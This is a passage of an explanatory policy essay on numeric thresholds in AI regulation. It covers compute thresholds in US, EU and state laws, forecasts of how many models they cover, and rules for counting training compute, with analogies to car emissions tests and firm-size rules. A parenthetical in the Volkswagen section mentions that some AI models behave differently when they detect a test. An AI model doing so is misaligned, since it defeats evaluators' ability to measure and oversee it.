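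The core-damage benchmark ignores the plant's surroundings, so it is the same for a reactor beside a city as for one in a desert. It also applies to one reactor at a time. A country with 100 reactors that all just met it could expect 100 × 10^-4 = 0.01 core-damage accidents a year, or about one a century. The public might well find that too many, even if each neighbour's own risk were tiny. Leaving these factors out gave engineers a number they could use while designing a plant, and anyone who thinks it too lax can see which assumption to challenge.

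AI law sets thresholds for harm and for training compute, but it lacks the risk estimate needed to connect them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Deriving the compute threshold from the harm threshold would require knowing how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause such an incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above 10^26 are particularly likely to be catastrophic. Reactor engineers could at least study known machines and count how often their pumps and valves failed.

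### Aiming at a number of models

The AI thresholds make more sense as attempts to catch a certain group of models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described the models of concern in general terms, such as their ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until the department did so, the duty would apply to models above a placeholder threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA.

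Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time. This seems to have been deliberate. Most supporters of SB 1047, which used the same number, defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The first model known to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

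The European Union chose 10^25, a tenth as much, because it wanted to include models that already existed. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission explained that the threshold would cover the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after weighing evidence such as test results and the number of users. The American order's placeholder rule applied to general-purpose models based on compute alone.

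A regulator can match its workload to its staff by setting a threshold that covers a certain number of models. But the reason for choosing that threshold soon goes out of date, because "the next generation" means a different set of models every year.

### Copying and bargaining

State legislators had begun copying the executive order's threshold before the order ended in January 2025. California's SB 1047 shows how bargaining can change which models a copied threshold covers. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered powerful models that needed less compute because methods had improved. After companies and others protested that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators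 removed that test and limited the bill to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs.

Both versions used the same compute figure, and at 2024 prices they covered the same very large training runs. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains how their coverage would have diverged over time. The first version required a model to meet either of two tests, so it could still have covered efficient models later on, while the second required both, so it would have excluded models that were cheap to train. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither version took effect.

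California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. It kept the 10^26 compute threshold, dropped the cost floor and added a second tier based on revenue. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report on each new model. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's author wanted to reach only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier", and its sponsors promised that smaller companies would not be burdened. These are good reasons to have a revenue threshold, but they would support $300 million or $1 billion just as well.

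New York initially identified large developers by how much they had spent. According to JD Supra, the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold at $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models. It also covered distilled models costing more than $5 million. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires similar abilities with much less compute. Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that these changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules.

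The amendments of March 2026 replaced most of New York's definitions with California's. They removed three things:

- the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute as well as exceeding 10^26 operations;
- the coverage of distilled models;
- the spending test for large developers, which became California's test of $500 million in revenue.

These changes did not all benefit industry. Without the cost floor, the law will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Leaving out distilled models makes it easier for a capable small model to fall outside the law. The revenue test exempts a start-up that has spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing from at least the heavier duties, but covers a large company from another industry that has trained a single model above the compute threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely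 with California* adds that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois copied both numbers in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026, and that takes effect at the start of 2027. As Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring developers above the revenue threshold to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, defines a frontier model the same way.

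| Law | Value | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Report on each new model |
| | plus $500 million revenue | Safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same two values | Much the same duties |
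| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | The same two values | Much the same duties, plus a yearly audit |

States have a sensible reason to copy one another's threshold. A company that trains one model for the whole country would rather calculate its compute once than satisfy several definitions, and Bommasani and colleagues consider agreement among states critical to keeping the burden down. But states copied the number after the reason for it had started to weaken. In 2023, 10^26 exceeded the training compute of every model on the market, which had stopped being true more than a year before Illinois adopted it.

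### How many models each line will catch

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 that have training compute figures in a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. Its estimated growth was 6.3 times a year based on the models in the list and 3.4 times a year based on another forecast. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

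Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, the models in the list took about 1.35 × 10^26 operations in total. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest, used 5 × 10^25 of that, and all the models within a factor of ten of it, including Gemini Ultra itself, used about 90%. For future years, they let the largest model's share vary from roughly 5% to 50%. A small share means many developers are training models nearly as large as the largest. The program added models of each size until it had used up the compute, and it repeated this process 1,000 times. The ranges below contain the middle 90% of the results.

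| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Only four models in the data had exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2023, but between 103 and 306 would by the end of 2028. The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year.

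Kumar and Manning tested the method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within the 90% range. They had fitted the method to those same years, however, which weakens this evidence. For the end of 2024, which they had not used for fitting, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, but they had supplied the size of that year's largest model as an input.

The forecast's count also differs somewhat from the number of models the laws would cover. Epoch AI's list leaves out obscure models, so the true numbers are probably higher, especially for models far behind the largest. Developers who modify someone else's model may fall under the EU's rules too. On the other hand, some of the models are available only in China, where neither European nor American regulators would deal with them.

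A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), extrapolated investment in the largest training runs and the number of notable models released each year. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The central figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030, it projected more than 200, with 61 and 528 in the same two scenarios. Both forecasts draw on the same list of models, which makes their agreement on 2027 less reassuring.

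Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or narrow the set of models covered. The problem may be smaller for the American states than it appears from the counts, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a dozen such companies could produce 81 models.

### Lines set relative to the largest model

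A threshold can also move with the technology. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that covers every new model using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model trained so far, which a regulator identifies for each three-month period. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. If the rule covered only models using at least about a third as much compute as the largest, the median would be 6 to 8.

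The figures for the relative line count only each year's new models, whereas the totals for fixed lines also include every earlier model. It is fairer to compare them with the number of models that cross a fixed line in a single year. Going by the medians, that would be roughly 48 in 2028 for the EU's line and 34 for 10^26. Fewer models still cross the relative line, and their number hardly grows.

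Keeping the number of covered models steady helps a regulator with a fixed budget, but whether it is safer depends on where the danger comes from. Tracking the largest models makes sense if the concern is surprises from models more powerful than any used before. But if a model can help someone build a weapon, that help is just as useful after other models overtake it. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute of frontier models. At that rate, a model as large as today's largest would fall outside a tenfold band in about a year and a half, even if it were still as dangerous. SB 1047's abandoned performance test instead set a fixed level of ability, that of a large model in 2024, and would have covered any later model that reached it, however little compute the model used.

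Relative thresholds are also harder for companies to plan around. Whether the rule covers a developer depends on the size of a competitor's model, which the competitor may keep secret, so the regulator would have to obtain and publish it. A single enormous training run could raise the threshold enough to exempt every other developer.

The EU's law combines a relative standard with a fixed number. As Maldonado points out, it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and a developer above 10^25 can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than those. A model that has fallen well behind can therefore be exempted, but its developer has to make the case, and the fixed number still determines which developers have to do so.

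## Writing the counting rules

Every numeric threshold needs a measuring procedure, and two procedures can give very different readings for the same car or AI model. European car regulators learned this over about fifteen years.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017, new types of car in the European Union got their official fuel consumption from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The pattern covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 kilometres per hour, with gentle acceleration. Instruments measured the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the exhaust, which rises and falls with the fuel burned. EU law held each manufacturer to a target for the average CO2 emissions of the cars it sold.

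Every car followed the same pattern, so buyers could compare the results. But the procedure left manufacturers room to lower their figures. The rollers had to imitate the drag of air and tyres, which manufacturers measured by letting a car coast on a test track. They could pick a smooth track and pump the tyres up hard. The air conditioning stayed off during the test, and the battery could start fully charged. Manufacturers could also declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one. Each of these gains was small, and they were largely legal.

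The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tracked the effect in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. The group compared official fuel-use figures with those recorded by drivers, leasing companies and car magazines, eventually for more than a million cars. Real fuel use exceeded the official figure by about 8% for new cars in 2001, 38% in 2013, 42% in 2015 and 2016, and 39% in 2017.

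Because the gap grew, much of the official progress had not happened. The official average for new cars fell 31%, from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016. Adding the gap, which was 8% in 2001 and 42% in 2016, gives about 184 and 168, a drop of only 9%. A constant gap would have done little harm, because regulators could have corrected for it by multiplying the official figures by a fixed factor.

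In 2017 the EU began replacing the test with a longer, faster one with stricter rules for preparing the car. The gap shrank at once but then grew again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to the ICCT's estimate from German drivers' records.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and removing them has a cost in fuel, equipment or upkeep. The company's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a laboratory test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and the rest of the time it turned them down. (Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test.)

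The ICCT exposed this largely by accident. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments, hoping to show that diesels could meet the country's strict limits. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed the California regulator's laboratory tests.

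After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next model year's diesels, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

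The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same gas under conditions that the software classified as ordinary driving. A more realistic laboratory test might not have caught the company, because engineers can program software to detect any test that always runs the same way.

The EU added a road test for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, in towns, on country roads and on motorways, without a fixed pattern of speeds that software could recognise. At first, a diesel could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Even this looser limit required a large cut, because the ICCT had found in 2014 that modern diesels averaged about seven times the laboratory limit on the road. Many diesels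 approved since the test began have stayed within the laboratory limit in ordinary driving.

The road test covers nitrogen oxides and soot-like particles but not fuel use. The EU instead requires new cars to carry a fuel meter, so that the Commission can compare real consumption with the official figures.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute has no official test at all. The developer estimates it and reports the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One is the formula based on parameters and tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

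training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 42 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and estimates that they achieve 40% of that peak. The total is about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. If the chips actually achieved 30%, the total would be about 5.4 × 10^25, so one doubtful input can change the total by a quarter.

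The two methods often disagree. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared them on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It proposes requiring developers to report both estimates and average them. Even this rule is hard to draft. The study's main text specifies a geometric mean and its annex a harmonic mean, though the two means are nearly the same when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.

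The Commission is less strict and lets a developer use any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30%, as long as it documents its assumptions. The developer must make an estimate before the main pretraining run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the EU's threshold. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total as later training adds to it.

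These guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date.

### What goes into the total

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53, California's law, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Commission starts from the broader principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

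| Compute spent on | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not mentioned | No |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | No |
| Models merged into the final one | Not mentioned | Yes |
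| Testing the finished model | Not mentioned | No |

Rules that count reinforcement learning can still produce very different totals, depending on which steps they include. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing one move in self-play takes about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move takes about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would count the self-play too, because the games depend on the program's current skill and would be much less useful for training a different program. Language models also generate attempts during reinforcement learning, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether that generation counts. The Commission's general principle would include it.

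*Synthetic data* is training material written by a model. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, but competitors could then use that data.

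Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other models could reuse, whether or not the data is public. They don't want a company that makes its own data to have a higher count than one that buys the same data. Their rule treats those two companies more fairly, but it would let a developer shift a lot of compute from training to data generation and leave that compute unreported.

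In *distillation*, the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate its outputs if these stay private. One argument for leaving out the teacher's training is that the developer of a large teacher on sale is already subject to the law. The argument is weaker if the developer keeps the teacher to itself and sells only the student. The guidelines do treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells, but it isn't clear whether teaching another model would count as such a process.

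The guidelines treat *abandoned work* less consistently. They exempt failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them, but they count discarded samples of synthetic data because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If a developer trains five full-size models and releases the best, the guidelines don't settle whether to count all five, as the reasoning about samples suggests, or only the one released, as the exemption for experiments suggests.

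Developers can also *merge* models by combining their parameters. Under the guidelines, they add up the compute that went into every merged model. Suppose two versions share a base that took 4 × 10^25 operations, and each then took another 10^25 of its own. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base only once, which gives a total of 6 × 10^25 instead of 10^26. They also warn that merging increases the count faster than it increases ability, so the rule may discourage developers from using a useful technique.

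### When a modified model counts as new

Under the guidelines, everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run counts as development of the same model, even after release. Many companies start from a model that someone else trained, and they normally take on a developer's duties only if their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

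For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a modification crosses the threshold if it uses more than 2 × 10^25, a third of the original compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It admits that few modifications are this large today.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute uses a substitute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the substitute is a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the model above, a company that can't find out the figure would take on the duties after one-sixth as much modification as a company that knows it. It therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though the developer has no obvious reason to provide it.

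Under the one-third rule, a model's combined training compute can also exceed the threshold without either company having the duties for systemic risk. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so neither company would normally have those duties. If the original developer had done the same extra training itself, it would have crossed the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model, since the one-third rule is only indicative.

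SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use, so lightly modifying a very large model does not make a company a frontier developer. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at changes in the model's behaviour. This is closer to what the law is meant to regulate, since a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal, but it requires testing the model.

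### Seven principles for counting

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for writing counting rules. Most address a way of manipulating the count, while others keep the rules practical or avoid punishing good behaviour.

| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count everything the project used | Developers can move work into stages that don't count |
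| Leave out free, open resources made by others | Nobody can trace their compute, and everyone can use them anyway |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Developers near the threshold would do less safety work |
| Accept reasonable estimates | Exact figures may not exist, for example for queries to another company's model |
| Require itemised reports that others can audit | Developers can hide doubtful estimates and exemptions in one total |
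| Let cost and compute each trigger the rule alone | Developers can trade one for the other |
| Update the rules regularly | New methods make old definitions useless |

Their example for the first principle is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported training cost was under $6 million. The model had learned partly from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and the figure left out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek disclosed in its report that the figure covered only the final training. But if a law allowed that way of counting, other developers would have a reason to copy it. The Commission's guidelines would also leave out R1's training, so they directly contradict the first principle on distillation.

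The second principle needs a safeguard, because a developer could release a half-trained model openly, download it again and call it a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

The third is the hardest to apply, because work that makes a model safer often also makes it more useful. Casper and colleagues would exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests, but they would make the developer justify each exemption in its report. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts all compute that changes the model's parameters, including refusal training.

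The sixth principle addresses how developers get data. Text written by people costs a lot of money but takes no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer could therefore stay under a compute threshold by hiring writers, or under a cost threshold by generating its data with a model. SB 1047's final version would have left both routes open because it covered only models that exceeded both thresholds.

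Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the principles are not a finished standard. "Count everything" doesn't settle whether the compute used for basic research that benefits ten later models counts toward the first, all ten or none. The Commission's exemption for lessons learned by people is easier to apply, though it leaves some compute uncounted.

### One model, three totals

Consider an invented model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 60 trillion tokens. Its pretraining takes

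6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data.

| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| All three | 1.07 × 10^26 |

Only the full count passes 10^26. SB 53 names the first two items, so on the most natural reading the total is 9.2 × 10^25 and the law doesn't cover the model. A regulator could argue that the law's list gives examples of what to include and that the synthetic data was part of the original training. On that reading, the model would be above the threshold and the developer would have to give California a report on it. New York took most of its definitions from California, so the same argument could arise there.

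Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.07 × 10^26, or 9.2 × 10^25 if the developer publishes the synthetic data. Both figures are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk either way. The counting rules affect the outcome only for models near a threshold. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, publishing the synthetic data would bring this model below it.

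Under the guidelines' 30% margin, a reported total of 1.07 × 10^26 would be acceptable if the true total were anywhere from about 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. That range is wider than the difference between the smallest and largest counts in the table.

### Checking the count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's law and President Biden's executive order both relied on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical check. Volkswagen's cheating came to light because outsiders could buy a car and measure its exhaust, but buying a model wouldn't let them measure how much compute went into it.

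Cloud companies' billing records already provide some evidence of which chips a customer used and for how long, but each company sees only its own part of that use, and developers that own their data centres don't appear in the records. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that track operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install widely.

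Even with a perfect meter, the counting rules would still need to be interpreted. The meter could show that a data centre performed 10^26 operations in a month, but not how many went into the model on sale and how many into an abandoned one.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates of compute, protecting employees who report false figures, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Outsiders can do the last of these without the developer's help. Because an unusually good result may come from better training methods, it can give a regulator a reason to ask for the records but can't prove that the developer undercounted.

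## How the regulated adapt to a threshold

A developer near a compute threshold can sometimes get under it by choosing a favourable way to count compute or by changing what it builds. Employers, carmakers and chip designers have done the same in response to numeric thresholds, and economists have found ways to measure how much they adjusted.

### Four responses

*Staying just below the line* is the simplest response. If a rule applies at 50 workers, an employer with 49 puts off hiring another. When many employers do this, an unusually large number of firms have exactly 49 workers, which economists call bunching. This is lawful and often what lawmakers want, as when a driver slows from 60 to 55 to obey a speed limit. But firms don't always do it. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) cites research suggesting that American livestock farms shrank to qualify for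 milder federal rules. It also cites research that found no sign of firms shrinking to escape the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms.

*Redesigning the product* means changing the feature that the rule measures and keeping the rest. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, so the German navy saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines and fitted much heavier guns than other ships of that size. The ships still exceeded the limit, and Germany under-declared their tonnage. A careless definition can make redesign very easy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the court that let the Rio mp3 player escape the Audio Home Recording Act observed that any recorder could do the same by passing the music through a computer first.

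*Splitting* turns one thing above a threshold into several things below it. A firm of 80 people becomes two firms of 40, or, as happened in the 1990s, a buyer links several computers that each fall under an export limit. Splitting works only if the law doesn't add the pieces together.

A firm can *move effort to what is not measured*, so that the measured number stays the same. If a law counts employees, for example, the firm can pay its current employees to work overtime instead of hiring more.

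| Response | Lawful? | Does it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below | Yes, if the reported figure is true | Not if a lower figure means less harm |
| Redesigning the product | Usually | Yes, if the new product does as much harm |
| Splitting | Unless the law adds up the parts | Usually |
| Moving effort elsewhere | Usually | Yes, if the unmeasured part matters as much |

Lying about the number is different from actually staying below the threshold, and is usually illegal. But the two can look exactly alike, which has caused trouble for researchers.

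### How bunching reveals a cost

Researchers can use bunching to work out how much people dislike crossing a threshold without asking them. They count the firms or products of each size, then estimate how many there would have been without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the sizes it shouldn't affect. The bunching is the excess over that curve on the favourable side of the threshold. The count should also fall below the curve at the sizes the bunched firms would otherwise have chosen.

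Researchers can estimate what a rule costs a firm from how far below their ideal size firms will stay to avoid it. Suppose that crossing a threshold of 50 employees costs a firm €20,000 a year. A firm that would ideally have 51 workers gives up very little profit by stopping at 49, so it stops, while a firm that would ideally have 200 would give up far more than €20,000, so it crosses. Some firm between these sizes would lose the same amount either way. If researchers can identify that firm and know roughly how profit depends on size, they can calculate the profit it would lose by staying below the threshold and use that as an estimate of the rule's cost.

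### French firms at 50 employees

Among other duties, French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council (elected staff representatives) with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with workers and report on every employment contract each month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these rules using tax records for every French firm from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main estimate uses data on manufacturing firms from 2000.

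In these records, the number of firms falls sharply between 49 employees and 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below 50 were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if the threshold had kept some of them from growing.

Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β. This gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. In the French data, β was about 1.8 and the line broke at 50 employees. The chart showed a bulge from about 46 to 49 employees and a valley from 50 to about 58, followed by a second straight line, parallel to the first but lower.

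The lower line turned out to matter most. A one-off cost of reaching 50 would produce a bulge and a valley, but a large firm would hardly notice it, and the line would recover its old height. A cost that grows with each worker makes every larger firm smaller than it would otherwise be, which lowers the whole line. In the model that Garicano and colleagues used, the height of the second line relative to the first is

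T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here τ is the cost of employing a worker above the threshold relative to the cost below it, and θ describes how output grows with staff. They took θ = 0.8 from earlier research, which means that doubling the workforce raises output by about 74%. They then estimated τ = 1.023 from the data, so the duties acted like a 2.3% tax on wages. With these values T is about 0.91, so beyond the valley there were about 9% fewer firms of each size than the first line predicts.

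The estimate is sensitive to θ, which can't be determined from the size data. With θ = 0.85 the implied tax falls to 1.7%, and with θ = 0.5 it rises to 5.9%.

Garicano and colleagues then compared France with an imaginary France that had no such duties. If wages could fall freely, the duties would cost about 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it time and money firms spend complying. Output lost because people work in the wrong firms would be only 0.02% of GDP. But France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, so wages can't fall freely. When wages could make only 70% of the adjustment, the estimated total rose to 3.4% of GDP, with about 140,000 people out of work. Rigid wages therefore account for more of the 3.4% than firms stopping at 49 employees. The estimate also leaves out wider benefits the duties may have, such as fewer accidents for the health service to treat.

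The study also found that annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold and that investment per worker rose too, so firms were expanding in ways the law didn't count. Splitting into smaller firms seems to have been less important. Firms that belonged to no larger group showed the same break at 50, and there was no jump in the number of new firms with 45 to 49 employees.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that many firms were lying about their headcount, because France had 2,190 inspectors and threatened heavy fines and prison. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu disagreed in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022). When they recalculated each firm's headcount from social security records, which employers file for each worker and can't easily falsify, the peak at 49 workers disappeared.

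As firms approached 50 employees by the recalculated count, the share that under-reported their headcount to the tax office rose from about 50% to about 70%. An unusual number of firms with 50 or 51 employees left out exactly enough to declare 49, and some firms declared 49 even when they were more than 20 employees over the threshold. They risked little, because the tax office generally doesn't use the headcount to calculate tax and so has no reason to fine firms for errors in it.

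Declaring a false size also seems to have helped firms avoid the duty to have a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when their declared size reached 50, but not when the size that legally triggers the duty reached 50.

This doesn't fully refute the earlier estimate. Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and found a weaker break but a similar cost, because their method relies more on the lower line than on the peak. Askenazy and colleagues think the true cost may well be smaller. If they are right, the economy lost less than the 2016 study suggested, but many workers went without a council that the law entitled them to. A pile-up in declared figures doesn't show whether firms stay small or only claim to. As with Volkswagen's cars, finding out took a second measurement that the companies couldn't easily control.

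### Cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy standards rewarded carmakers for making cars heavier, because the targets became easier in steps as weight increased. Under the standard that applied until 2008, a car of 1,510 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car of 1,520 kilograms had a target of only 10.5. Each company's cars had to meet their targets on average, so a company could relax its overall target by adding a few kilograms to a car slightly under a step.

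Ito and Sallee studied all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into bins 10 kilograms wide and fitted a smooth curve to every bin except those at the steps. The extra cars at each step must have come from lighter weights, so Ito and Sallee raised the curve over the lighter cars until its total matched the actual number of cars. To be cautious, they assumed that no car had moved up more than one step.

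At the 1,520-kilogram step, the curve predicted about 104 vehicle versions from 2001 to 2008, but there were about 389. The 285 extra versions had gained 115 kilograms on average. Across the whole market, the policy made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms.

In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, and the peaks moved to the new steps. It is very hard to doubt that the standard caused the peaks, because buyers had no reason of their own to suddenly prefer cars that weighed 1,660 kilograms.

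Ito and Sallee made a rough estimate of one part of the cost. A heavier car protects the people inside it but is more dangerous to everyone else. Other researchers had found that an extra 454 kilograms (1,000 pounds) raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. With a life valued at $9.3 million, the cost is

(110 ÷ 454) × 0.0009 × $9,300,000 ≈ $2,030 per heavier car.

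Japan buys about 5 million new cars a year. If 10% of them are heavier, the cost is about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 more deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. This estimate excludes the extra fuel.

All of it was lawful, and the weight classes served a purpose, because a single target would have demanded much more from the makers of large cars. Ito and Sallee show that a government can ease that burden without rewarding weight by setting one target for all companies and letting those that beat it sell credits to those that miss it.

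A standard that varied smoothly with weight, instead of in steps, would still have rewarded every added kilogram, but the response would have spread over all weights, leaving no peaks for a researcher to find. The United States now uses a smooth standard based on the area between a car's wheels.

### Chip export controls since 2022

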